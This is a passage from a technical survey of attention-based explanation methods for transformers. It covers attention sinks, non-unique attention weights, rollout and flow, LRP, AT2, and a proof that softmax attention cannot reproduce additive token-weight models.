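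A decoder's first position attends only to itself, so a fixed start token there has the same value vectors for every input and can't carry any information about the text. Most of the colour in an average heat-map of such a model would then lie on that token.

The usual explanation is that the sink's value vector is short, so a head with nothing to add can give the sink most of its weight and output almost nothing. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the vector's direction also matters. The first token's value vectors had a cosine of about −0.2 with those of later tokens, while those of later tokens had a cosine of about +0.2 with each other, so the sink partly cancels the other tokens' contributions.

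A head's output can therefore be shortest before the sink has all the weight. Suppose the start token's weight in the table rises while the weights of "superb" and "plot" stay in a two-to-one ratio. The output shrinks to zero when the start token's weight reaches 0.88, then grows to a length of 0.5 when it reaches 1. In real heads the vectors are only partly opposed, so the output gets shorter without vanishing. Cunningham and Muça Cirone observed this pattern in LLaMA-3.1-8B.

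They then scaled the first token's value vectors towards zero in layers 2 to 30. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, rose steadily. This should not happen if the first token only absorbs surplus attention. They propose that the sink counteracts a drift that builds up from many small weights on tokens with similar directions. The rise in perplexity fits this account, but it would also fit a simpler one, in which the sink adds a constant vector that later layers have come to depend on.

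### Removing tokens by each measure

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested whether contribution weights identify important tokens better than attention does. They used four decoder models (Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B) and two datasets, GSM8K (school maths problems) and FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages). In each head, they averaged the scores each token received from its own and all later positions, and ranked the tokens by this average. They then set the projected value vectors of the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer. They measured comprehensiveness as the rise in perplexity after removing the top tokens, and sufficiency as the rise after removing the bottom ones.

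They compared four scores:

- the attention weight
- the attention weight times the length of the value vector
- the same product divided by the length of the layer's output
- the absolute value of the contribution weight

On GSM8K, contribution weights did best for every model and every removal rate, and raw attention did worst overall. Each addition to the formula helped, and adding direction helped most. The order was the same on FineWeb-Edu, except for a deviation in DeepSeek-7B when top tokens were removed. The paper also reports LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy on question-answering and reasoning tasks, including MMLU, BoolQ and Winogrande. The model kept its original accuracy up to higher removal rates when tokens were selected for removal by contribution weight. The paper plots these results as curves without a table, so the advantage is hard to quantify.

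The test suits contribution weights in one respect, because setting a value vector to zero removes exactly $\alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j$ and leaves all attention weights in that layer unchanged. Deleting the word from the text would also redistribute its attention weight, which contribution weights don't account for. The test ignores the sign of the contribution weights, so it provides no evidence that a negative one identifies a token that works against the prediction.

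The treatment of sinks is a more serious qualification. In the main test, Cunningham and Muça Cirone protected sinks from removal, defining them as tokens whose cosine similarity with the start token was above 0.95. Without this protection, removing the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately, while removing those with the highest contribution weights did more gradual damage. They conclude that attention weights wrongly mark sinks as critical tokens. But a comprehensiveness test counts a large loss as success, and by this standard the attention weights correctly identified the vectors the models most depended on.

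The opposite test, which removed the lowest-ranked tokens first, supports the same conclusion. Qwen3-8B has several attention sinks, and most of the measures ranked them low, so the test removed them early and performance fell. The evidence supports using contribution weights to rank the tokens that carry content, but not to rank everything the model needs.

### Different weights with the same output

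Suppose a head averages three tokens whose values are the single numbers 0, 1 and 2. Weights of (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) both give an output of 1. A heat-map of the first set highlights the outer two tokens and a heat-map of the second highlights the middle one, but the rest of the model receives the same number. Any two sets of weights that give the same output in this example differ by a multiple of (1, −2, 1), because its entries sum to zero and its dot product with the values is also zero.

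Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, generalised this to whole vectors. Let $T$ be the matrix whose rows are the projected value vectors of the $n$ tokens. Adding $\tilde a$ to one token's attention weights changes neither the head's output nor the sum of the weights if

$$\tilde a\,T = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde a\,\mathbf{1} = 0$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The vectors that satisfy the first condition form the null space of $T$. A value vector has only 64 coordinates in BERT before the projection, and the projection can't add new dimensions. The first condition therefore amounts to at most 64 independent equations, and the second adds one. With 66 or more tokens there are more unknowns than equations, so non-zero solutions always exist. Shorter texts have them only if their value vectors happen to be linearly dependent in a suitable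 way.

Attention weights can't be negative, and these equations don't enforce that. But Brunner and colleagues point out that softmax weights are always above zero, so we can add a small enough multiple of $\tilde a$ without making any of them negative. There is little room to do this when nearly all the weight is on one token. Their proof therefore guarantees that other valid weights exist, but not that they look different on a heat map. Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights did look different, but they preserved only the final prediction, and only approximately.

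Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, raise a different objection. The model calculates its weights from queries and keys, so an alternative set of weights is realistic only if queries and keys could produce it. The table of scores before softmax is a product of the query and key matrices, so its rank can't exceed the key size, which is again 64. Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed 1,000 alternative sets of weights per review for IMDB reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, all meeting the earlier conditions. Every set required a table of higher rank than the head could produce.

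This narrows the result without overturning it. Random alternatives may all fail even if some special ones exist, and Bhardwaj and colleagues still consider the weights prone to being non-unique. Their limit also applies to the weights of all tokens together, but in the last layer of a classifier that uses only the CLS vector, only the CLS row matters. A table that repeats this row has rank one, so the limit excludes nothing there.

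Whether attention weights are unique also depends partly on the model's design. Bhardwaj and colleagues built a one-layer transformer with value vectors of 512 coordinates and found no null space for inputs of up to about 380 tokens. With keys of size 64, its accuracy on IMDB was 0.877, compared with 0.803 for the standard design, so unique weights did not reduce accuracy on this task.

Another option is to keep the model and remove the part of the weights that has no effect. Brunner and colleagues project the attention weights onto the null space of $T$, subtract this projection from the weights, and call the remainder effective attention. With the values 0, 1 and 2, both (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) reduce to (0, 0.2, 0.4). These numbers no longer sum to one, and in other cases some are negative. In BERT, effective attention was identical to ordinary attention for texts shorter than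 64 tokens, and the correlation between the two fell as texts got longer. The peak on SEP in the middle layers disappeared, which agrees with the norm-based analysis. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that their measure works at any text length and shows how strongly a short vector reduces a token's influence, whereas effective attention removes only the part of the weights that cancels completely.

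Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, want attention weights that people can still read as proportions. Like Jain and Wallace, they expect different weights to lead to different predictions if attention is a faithful explanation. Their "efficient attention" removes only the component that satisfies both equations above. The resulting weights are unique and sum to one, and both sets of weights in the example become (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

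Efficient attention can be negative, although they also claim to prove that it can't. With the same values, weights of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) become roughly (0.82, 0.33, −0.15). Efficient attention therefore isn't always a probability distribution, so it loses its main advantage over effective attention.

Like the alternative weights of Jain and Wallace, non-uniqueness shows only that the output did not require the weights that the model used.

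### After the average

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) studies a model small enough that explanations of its predictions can be derived as formulas. The model has one attention layer with several heads, and a linear layer turns each head's CLS output into a number. The model averages these numbers and classifies a review as positive if the average is above zero. It has no skip connection or feed-forward network.

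With one head, we can write $s_t$ for the number that the linear layer gives for token $t$'s value vector. The model's output is then

$$f = \sum_t \alpha_t s_t$$

An attention-based explanation shows $\alpha_t$ or, with several heads, the mean or maximum of $\alpha_t$ over the heads, which can differ a lot. It leaves out $s_t$, which includes the effect of the linear layer and determines the sign of the token's contribution. If $s_t$ is zero, the token adds nothing to the prediction, whatever its attention weight.

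The gradient with respect to the token's embedding $e_t$ does include the linear layer:

$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t\Bigl[\,W_v^\top W_\ell^\top + \frac{s_t - f}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,W_k^\top q\Bigr]$$

Here $W_v$ and $W_k$ are the matrices that produce values and keys, $W_\ell$ is the linear layer and $q$ is the query of CLS. A small change in the embedding changes the token's value vector, which gives the first term, and its attention weight, which gives the second. More weight on a token raises the output only if $s_t$ is above the average $f$, as in the leave-one-out formula for a single head.

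The dot product with the embedding gives gradient × input, where $z_t = q\cdot k_t/\sqrt{d_k}$ is the token's score before softmax:

$$\alpha_t s_t + \alpha_t z_t\,(s_t - f)$$

For LIME, Lopardo and colleagues derive an approximation for long texts and many samples:

$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\,\bigl(\alpha_t s_t - \alpha_{h} s_{h}\bigr)$$

LIME replaces a deleted word with a token for unknown words, and $\alpha_h$ and $s_h$ are that token's attention weight and value score in the same position. The factor 3/2 is the same for all words, so it doesn't affect their ranking. A word's score is near zero if the word and its replacement contribute equally, so the choice of replacement can change the explanation.

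Suppose a token has an attention weight of 0.3 and $s_t$ = −2 in a text with $f$ = 0.5. It contributes −0.6 to the output, but attention gives +0.3. LIME gives −0.9 if the replacement token contributes nothing. Gradient × input gives −1.35 if $z_t$ is 1, but +0.15 if $z_t$ is −1. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so $z_t$ can have either value with the same attention weights and the same output. Gradient × input, like attention, can therefore have the wrong sign, for a reason unrelated to the token's contribution.

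In Lopardo and colleagues' example review, all the methods gave "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and gradient × input marked it as negative. Only the two attention-based explanations ranked "popular" as the most important word. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME offer more insight than attention weights because they account for the linear layer. The formulas support this, but they also show that LIME and the gradient methods measure different things, so anyone replacing attention weights still has to choose between them.

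The LIME formula assumes that the text fills only a small part of a fixed window and that the empty positions also receive attention. Replacing one word then hardly changes the softmax total, so the other words keep their weights. This is why the formula contains $s_t$ and not its distance from the average. If a model gives no attention to empty positions, deleting words from a short text can shift much more weight to the remaining words, as in the two-token head. The proof also requires all words to be different, but this seems to matter less, since the formula closely matched LIME's actual scores for a review of 99 tokens with 71 distinct words.

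Contribution weights don't capture the effect of the linear layer either, because they compare each token with the output of the attention layer, not with the prediction. Suppose a linear layer after the head in the table uses only the second coordinate. Then "superb" (contribution weight 1.07) adds 0.2 to the prediction, "plot" (0.40) subtracts 0.2, and the start token (−0.47) adds nothing.

In a full transformer, feed-forward networks and further attention layers replace the single linear layer. Because these are not linear, the same vector can raise the log odds in one text and lower them in another, and a token no longer has a fixed $s_t$. Lopardo and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas may not apply to such models.

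## Do methods that combine attention across layers do better?

Attention weights in the later layers of a transformer apply to mixtures of tokens, so we may learn little about the fifth word from a large weight on position 5.

In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a small encoder with six layers and eight heads to predict whether the verb after a phrase such as "the key to the cabinets" should be singular or plural. In the example they plotted, attention patterns were distinct only in the first couple of layers, and the weights were almost uniform above the third layer. They proposed two methods, rollout and flow, for tracing attention back to the input. Both use only the attention weights, which Abnar and Zuidema averaged over the heads in each layer.

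### Attention rollout

Rollout treats an attention weight as the proportion of information that passes from one position to another. To account for the skip connection, it replaces each layer's attention matrix $W$ with $A = 0.5W + 0.5I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. This gives attention and the skip connection equal shares, regardless of the actual vectors' lengths. Rollout then multiplies the resulting matrices from all layers together.

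Take two tokens and two layers. Each row shows how one position divides its attention between the two positions below it:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.6 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.95 & 0.05 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the classifier uses the vector at the first position, the raw weights in layer 2 are 0.4 for the first token and 0.6 for the second. Rollout gives the first token 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.785 and the second token 0.215. The order changes because the first position keeps half of its vector at each layer and the second position takes 40 per cent of its content from the first token in layer 1.

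Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout by replacing each word in turn with a token for unknown words and recording the change in the probability of the correct answer. The table gives the rank correlation between these changes and the scores for the CLS token at each layer, averaged across 2,000 sentences.

| Score | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
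| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Rollout does far better than raw attention at the last layer. But raw attention in the first layer, where each position still holds a single token, does almost as well as rollout over all six layers (0.69 against 0.71). Measured against gradients, first-layer attention and rollout are again nearly equal, at 0.53 and 0.54, while flow reaches 0.61. So in this model, much of the information rollout recovers was already in the first layer's weights.

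The success also didn't carry over to a pretrained model. On 100 film-review sentences with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the correlation with gradients at the last layer was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

### What happens to rollout in deep models

Each matrix in the product averages the rows of the one below, so multiplying many of them tends to make the rows alike. In the example, the first token's share differs between the two positions by 0.55 after one layer and by 0.25 after two.

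Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measured this in encoders that predict a person's age from 72 blood and clinical variables, with one token per variable. They used the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total absolute difference between any two rows. It is 0 when all rows are identical and 1 when two rows don't overlap. The coefficient fell from 0.17 with three layers to 0.00076 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20, while prediction accuracy hardly changed. In the deep models, rollout therefore gives nearly the same scores whichever position we start from.

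The shared scores were not quite uniform, and training made them less so. Their summed absolute difference from a uniform distribution was about 0.15 in trained models and 0.02 in untrained ones. Even in trained models, moving only about 7.5 per cent of the total would make all 72 scores equal, and the ranking depends on these small differences. The ranking's top six variables overlapped by 50 to 78 per cent with those of an approximate SHAP method, but the full rankings agreed only weakly. Biccari and colleagues treat rollout as a description of how attention spreads, not as a faithful explanation of the prediction.

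The problem is worse in decoders, because the first position attends only to itself. Any share that rollout assigns to the first token stays there, and each layer adds to it. In a 12-layer decoder with three tokens and uniform attention over the visible positions, rollout from the last position gives the first token 94 per cent of the total. Attention sinks would make the first token's share grow faster. Abnar and Zuidema warn of this bias towards early tokens and recommend normalising for the number of positions each token can see before using either method on a decoder.

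*AtMan* (2023), which introduces a perturbation method that manipulates attention, tested rollout on a generative decoder. On the question-answering dataset SQuAD, rollout's mean average precision was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for AtMan. The makers of a rival method ran this test, and rollout was not designed for generative decoders, but people who want to explain current language models are working with the same kind of model.

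### Attention flow and its Shapley values

Attention flow treats the same weights as capacities, like the widths of pipes. A token's score is the largest amount that can flow between it and the position of interest without exceeding any capacity. Along a single path, rollout multiplies the weights, whereas flow takes the smallest one.

In the example, up to 0.7 can reach the first token through the first position and up to 0.3 through the second, so its flow is 1.0. Up to 0.05 can reach the second token through the first position and up to 0.3 through the second, so its flow is 0.35. The two scores sum to 1.35 because flow computes each token's maximum separately and can count the same capacity for both.

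Flow also takes a lot of computation. According to Abnar and Zuidema, the amount grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so doubling the length of a text multiplies it by 16. For this reason, *AtMan* rules out flow for large language models.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argue that flow has a theoretical advantage despite this drawback, because attention flows can be Shapley values, which divide a payoff fairly among the players of a game. In their game, the players are the tokens or vectors of one layer, and a group's payoff is the total attention flow through its members. Their proof assumes that blocking one player doesn't change the flow through the others, since players in the same layer aren't connected to each other.

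In *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) show that this assumption is false, because tokens in the same layer can compete for capacity further on. This happens in the two-token example, where the first token alone allows a flow of 1.0 and the second alone allows 0.35, but both together allow only 1.0. If we recompute the maximum flow for each group of tokens, the Shapley values are 0.825 and 0.175, which differ from the flows.

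Ethayarajh and Jurafsky compute the maximum flow once, for the whole network, and block players afterwards. That makes the contributions independent, but the maximum flow is not unique. The total of 1.0 can be split into 1.0 through the first token and 0 through the second, or 0.65 and 0.35, or anything in between. Metzger and colleagues point out that two interchangeable tokens could then receive unequal scores, which Shapley values do not allow.

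Their own version computes a separate maximum for each token and defines a group's payoff as the sum of its members' maxima. Flows are then Shapley values, but Metzger and colleagues call the result trivial. Any list of numbers, including raw attention weights, can be Shapley values if a group's payoff is the sum of its members' numbers. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky claim that raw attention weights and rollout scores can't be the Shapley values of any game, but their proof for attention weights assumes a particular payoff, in which an absent token's attention goes to the others.

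The choice of payoff matters more than the proof. SHAP divides up the model's output, whereas these games divide up attention flow. Reversing the sign of the final classifier would flip every prediction without changing any flow. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that the result holds only for total flow, which they take to reflect the model's confidence but not whether it is correct. Even the link to confidence is doubtful, since flow leaves out the value vectors and the classifier.

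### Adding gradients and value vectors

Rollout has the same limitation, because it gives one map per input whether we ask why a review might be positive or why it might be negative. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout doesn't distinguish between classes, but still uses it on image transformers because it stays close to how the model routes information.

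Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, address this by replacing the attention matrix of each layer before multiplying. For a chosen class, they compute

$$\bar A = I + \text{mean over heads of } \bigl(\nabla A \odot R\bigr)^+$$

Here $\nabla A$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to each attention weight, and $R$ is the relevance that a form of LRP assigns to that weight. $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the plus sign means negative products are set to zero.

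The gradient shows whether a token counts for or against a class, which a heat-map of attention doesn't. In the one-layer model of Lopardo and colleagues, the output is $\sum_t \alpha_t s_t$, so the gradient with respect to $\alpha_t$ is $s_t$, which shows whether the token's value vector supports the positive class. A token with a weight of 0.8 and $s_t$ = −1 would dominate rollout's map, but with this method it appears only in the map for the negative class. The method never gives a token a negative score, so a reader has to compare the two maps to see the evidence on both sides.

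Chefer and colleagues report that their method clearly outperformed earlier ones on image and text benchmarks. The text benchmark measured plausibility, because it scored agreement with passages that people had marked as evidence. Some of the image tests removed parts of the picture, which is closer to testing faithfulness.

Another approach is to follow each token's vector through whole layers. After an attention layer with a skip connection, the vector at position $i$ is

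$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\tilde v_j$$

summed over all heads. If we hold the attention weights fixed, this is a sum, so each input token can have its own running vector, and the running vectors add up to the real one. Because they keep their lengths and directions, two contributions can cancel, which is impossible in rollout. GlobEnc and DecompX are methods that decompose whole layers.

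Any such decomposition is difficult because the feed-forward network is not linear. Suppose one of its units outputs its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise, and two tokens contribute −1 and 2 to the input. The unit outputs 1, but the tokens would separately produce 0 and 2. The decomposition needs a rule for dividing the 1 between them, and the final scores depend on that rule.

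### Relevance propagation compared with leave-one-out

LRP also needs a rule for each operation in the network. Attention is hard to write a rule for because each head multiplies attention weights by value vectors, and both depend on the input. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two solutions. CP-LRP, from Ali and colleagues (2022), treats the attention weights as constants and passes all relevance to the values. AttnLRP, from Achtibat and colleagues (2024), splits relevance equally between the values and the attention weights, then passes the weights' share back through softmax to the queries and keys.

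In the two-token head introduced at the start, CP-LRP assigns 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 to A and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 to B. The leave-one-out scores were −0.8 for A and +0.2 for B. They differ because removing a token shifts attention to the remaining one, and CP-LRP doesn't include that shift.

AttnLRP does try to account for the change in weights. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ before softmax and $y$ is the output, its rules assign to that score the relevance

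$$R(z_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, z_i\,\alpha_i\,(v_i - y)$$

The bracket has the right sign, negative for A and positive for B. But the formula also contains $z_i$, so it has the same flaw as gradient × input. Scores of 1.39 and 0 give the same attention weights as 0 and −1.39, yet the formula assigns −0.11 to A's score and 0 to B's in the first case, and 0 to A's and −0.11 to B's in the second.

For the main test, You and colleagues used two already fine-tuned BERT classifiers, one for SST and one for the longer IMDB reviews, and correlated each method's scores with leave-one-out scores. They also removed tokens in order of relevance, starting from the most relevant and, separately, from the least relevant, and measured the gap between the two curves. A larger gap means the ranking separates important from unimportant tokens better.

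| Method | SST, correlation with leave-one-out | SST, deletion gap | IMDB, correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB, deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

Rollout is almost useless for predicting how removing a word affects these models. CP-LRP does much better than AttnLRP on SST, even though CP-LRP leaves out a real effect of deletion. The two do about equally well on IMDB.

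You and colleagues then treated the attention weights as constants in only some of BERT's 12 layers. On SST, doing this in the last six layers raised the correlation to 0.55, slightly above the result for all 12, while doing it in the first six raised it only to 0.29. They conclude that the softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and late layers. The IMDB results only partly support this. The best correlation, 0.30, came from treating the weights as constants in the first seven to nine layers, and treating them as constants in the last two alone lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20.

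They suggest two reasons for the damage. When the scores before softmax are all alike, attention is uniform by default, yet LRP spreads relevance over the tokens as if this reflected evidence. The softmax rule is also a linear approximation around the current scores, which may not hold for a change as large as deleting a token. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the softmax rule, because CP-LRP also drops the half-and-half split.

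That equal split can give different explanations for two models that compute the same function. Suppose a network multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. If it multiplies 2 by 3 first, splitting relevance in half at each step gives the three inputs 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. You et al. confirmed this problem in small attention models without softmax, where AttnLRP's scores for two equivalent versions had a correlation of only 0.79. In a standard transformer, softmax comes between the multiplications and prevents this particular reordering.

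These results matter in practice because LRP needs one forward and one backward pass, whereas leave-one-out needs one run of the model per token. A simpler rule can make LRP a better fast substitute for leave-one-out. Attention weights can still change when a word is removed, but using AttnLRP's estimate of that change can be worse than using no estimate.

Leave-one-out is also a questionable standard. On IMDB, its deletion gap was less than half that of either LRP method. One likely reason is that long reviews are redundant, which also made single erasures hard for Serrano and Smith to interpret. You et al. also removed IMDB tokens in blocks of 16 for the deletion curves, which puts scores for single tokens at a disadvantage.

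### Learning how much each head should count

Rollout and flow both begin by averaging the heads, although heads do different things. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example. The language model Phi-3.5-mini read a report of an American football game and answered that the kicker's shortest field goal was 21 yards. One head in layer 19 attended to "27", "21" and "25", the lengths of his three field goals, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to apparently unrelated words. The average attention over all heads was highest on a seemingly arbitrary token.

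Their method, AT2, learns one coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ for each head $h$ in each layer $\ell$. The score of a piece of text $s$, which can be a token or a sentence, is

$$\tau_s = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that the head gives to $s$, averaged over the tokens of the answer. To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues blocked attention to a random half or so of the source tokens and recorded how likely the model still was to generate the same sentence. They did this 32 times for each of 2,000 training examples. They then adjusted the coefficients until the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlated as well as possible with the log odds of the sentence. AT2 therefore predicts the effect of removing text, and its authors define influence as exactly that effect.

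AT2 was tested on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, with tasks such as summarising news and answering questions from documents. Tests with DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, which writes out intermediate reasoning, also measured which parts of that reasoning influenced the final answer. AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and a gradient score. It did about as well as fitting a new linear surrogate to each example using many deletions, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did badly. Coefficients learned from a general dataset worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

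Training AT2 takes roughly as much compute as 64,000 forward passes of the model. After that, scoring an answer takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even if the attention weights have to be recomputed. A separate surrogate requires at least 32 passes per answer for similar quality, so AT2 uses less compute overall after about 2,000 answers.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to shorten prompts. On HotpotQA, where each question comes with several passages and only two are relevant, keeping just the highest-scoring passages improved the models' answers. The gain was larger than with averaged attention or with a separate surrogate based on 32 deletions.

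These results suggest that raw attention contains a good deal of information about which text matters, but that looking at the weights isn't enough to identify the heads that hold it. Finding the useful heads took deletion experiments on each model. These heads were concentrated in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread across the layers of the other two models, so there is no obvious rule for choosing them.

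AT2 also does not trace attention back through the layers. It counts a weight on a position in any layer towards the token that started there, yet its predictions are good. Skip connections may keep the representations at many positions close enough to their original tokens, or the learned coefficients may favour heads for which this is true. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did not compare AT2 with rollout, so their experiments don't show whether tracing attention through the layers would improve the predictions once the heads have suitable coefficients.

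## Why can't softmax attention add up token weights?

AT2, LIME and SHAP all add up token scores. Their sums could be exact if the transformer itself computed a sum of token weights. Leemann and colleagues proved that a transformer without positional embeddings can't do this, except in trivial cases. Positional embeddings are vectors that many models add to the token embeddings to mark each token's position.

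### The claim

Take an additive model with offset $b$ and weights that may depend on position, and let $C$ be the maximum length of a text, at least two tokens. Suppose that some token $\tau$ has a non-zero weight $w_j(\tau)$ at some position $j \geq 2$. Then no choice of parameters for a one-layer transformer, whether encoder or decoder, gives

$$F(t) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{|t|} w_i(t_i)$$

for every sequence $t$ of 1 to $C$ tokens.

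The proof requires a range of lengths because it compares a shorter sequence with a longer one. It doesn't cover a transformer that only receives texts of one length. The non-zero weight has to be at position 2 or later because measuring the effect of a first token would require comparing a one-token text with an empty one, for which softmax has no output.

### The proof

In a one-layer transformer, the output depends on only two vectors. One is the embedding $e(t_r)$ of the token at position $r$, where the classification head sits, and it arrives through the skip connection. The other is the attention head's weighted average. So

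$$F(t) = g\Bigl(e(t_r),\ \sum_j \alpha_{rj} v_j\Bigr)$$

where $g$ stands for everything after the average, including the feed-forward network and the classification head.

Now give the model $k$ copies of $\tau$. Without positional embeddings, all copies have the same embedding, and therefore the same query, key and value vector $v$. Every score before softmax is then the same number $s$, so each copy gets the attention weight

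$$\alpha_{rj} = \frac{\exp(s)}{k\exp(s)} = \frac{1}{k}, \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{k}\,v = v$$

Neither $e(\tau)$ nor $v$ depends on $k$, so $g$ receives the same two vectors for one copy as for ten, and $F$ returns the same number.

By contrast, the additive model's outputs for $j-1$ and $j$ copies differ by exactly $w_j(\tau)$, which is not zero. No transformer of this kind can match both outputs, which completes the proof.

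If "superb" has a weight of 2 at every position and the offset is zero, the additive model's output rises from 2 for one copy of the word to 20 for ten. The transformer returns the same value for all ten sequences. Even the best such value, 11, is wrong by 9 for one copy and for ten.

The proof places no restriction on $g$, so a bigger feed-forward network doesn't help. The proof also holds for any rule that turns equal scores into equal weights that sum to one, so it doesn't depend on the exponential in softmax.

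### More heads, a causal mask and more layers

With several heads, $g$ receives one average per head. Each head has its own value vector for $\tau$, but averaging $k$ copies of that vector gives the same vector for any $k$, so the output of $g$ doesn't depend on $k$.

A decoder's causal mask puts zero weight on later tokens, so position $i$ averages the first $i$ copies with weight $1/i$ each. The copies are identical vectors, so their average is the same at every position.

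For deeper models, Leemann and colleagues use induction over the layers. Their lemma concerns a set of sequences, here $j-1$ copies of $\tau$ and $j$ copies of $\tau$. If the input vectors to a layer are identical across all positions in both sequences, then the layer's output vectors are also all identical. The lemma has to cover every position, not only the one with the classification head, because the next layer attends to all of them.

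At the first layer, every position holds $e(\tau)$, so the lemma applies there and then at each later layer in turn. The classification head receives the same vector for both sequences, which gives the same contradiction as before. Extra layers therefore don't let the model count the copies.

### The exceptions

If all the weights from position 2 onwards are zero, the additive model reduces to $b + w_1(t_1)$, which is either constant or depends only on the first token. The proposition doesn't exclude such functions. An encoder with its classification head on the first token can compute them easily, since the skip connection delivers that token's embedding and the model can ignore the attention output.

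For a linear model, only the constant function escapes, because a non-zero weight at position 1 is also a non-zero weight at position 2.

The proposition doesn't guarantee that every transformer can compute the exceptions. A one-layer decoder without positional embeddings produces the same final output for "A B C" and "B A C", because its last position averages the same three value vectors with the same weights. That output therefore can't depend only on the first token.

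A deeper decoder can avoid this limitation. *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (2024) proves that a decoder block can mark the first position, even without a start token or positional embeddings, if the first two tokens differ. The block compares each token's embedding with the average of all embeddings up to that position. The two are equal at the first position. If all embeddings have the same length, the two are equal at a later position only when every token so far is the same. A causal mask can therefore provide information about position, but not in a sequence of identical tokens, which is the case the impossibility proof uses.

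Leemann and colleagues also state the result in the other direction. If a transformer's output is neither constant nor fixed by the first token, no additive model is equivalent to it. Every additive model therefore differs from the transformer on at least one input, but the result doesn't establish how many such inputs there are or whether they look like ordinary text.

### "Perfect" and "worst"

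To illustrate the problem, Leemann and colleagues give the log odds that a four-layer BERT outputs for five very short inputs. This BERT has positional embeddings, so the proof doesn't strictly cover it, but its outputs show the same behaviour. The right-hand column shows the condition that an additive model with position-dependent weights must meet to match each output.

| Input | BERT's log odds | Requirement for the additive model |
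|---|---|---|
| "perfect" | 2.5 | $b + w_1(\text{perfect}) = 2.5$ |
| "perfect perfect" | 2.5 | $w_2(\text{perfect}) = 0$ |
| "worst" | −2.6 | $b + w_1(\text{worst}) = -2.6$ |
| "worst worst" | −2.5 | $w_2(\text{worst}) = 0.1$ |
| "worst perfect" | 0.0 | $b + w_1(\text{worst}) + w_2(\text{perfect}) = 0.0$ |

Adding the third and second rows gives −2.6 + 0 = −2.6 for "worst perfect", but BERT outputs 0.0. Leemann and colleagues print a prediction of +2.6 because they add the weights for the reverse order, "perfect worst". The correct sum still contradicts BERT's output.

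A different offset doesn't help, because $b$ cancels out. Any additive model must satisfy

$$F(\text{worst perfect}) = F(\text{worst}) + F(\text{perfect perfect}) - F(\text{perfect})$$

and BERT's outputs violate this by 2.6, far more than rounding could explain. An additive model can still come closer by spreading the error. The best compromise is off by 0.65 on each of the four inputs in this equation. To achieve this, it has to give the second "perfect" a weight of 1.3, although adding that word didn't change BERT's output at all.

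The contradiction depends on the repeated words. A linear model with an offset of −0.1, a weight of 2.6 for "perfect" and a weight of −2.5 for "worst" exactly matches BERT's outputs for "perfect", "worst" and "worst perfect". But it predicts 5.1 for "perfect perfect" and −5.1 for "worst worst", about twice BERT's values. When two words of opposite sentiment cancel out, we can't tell whether the model added or averaged them, but we can when the same word is repeated.

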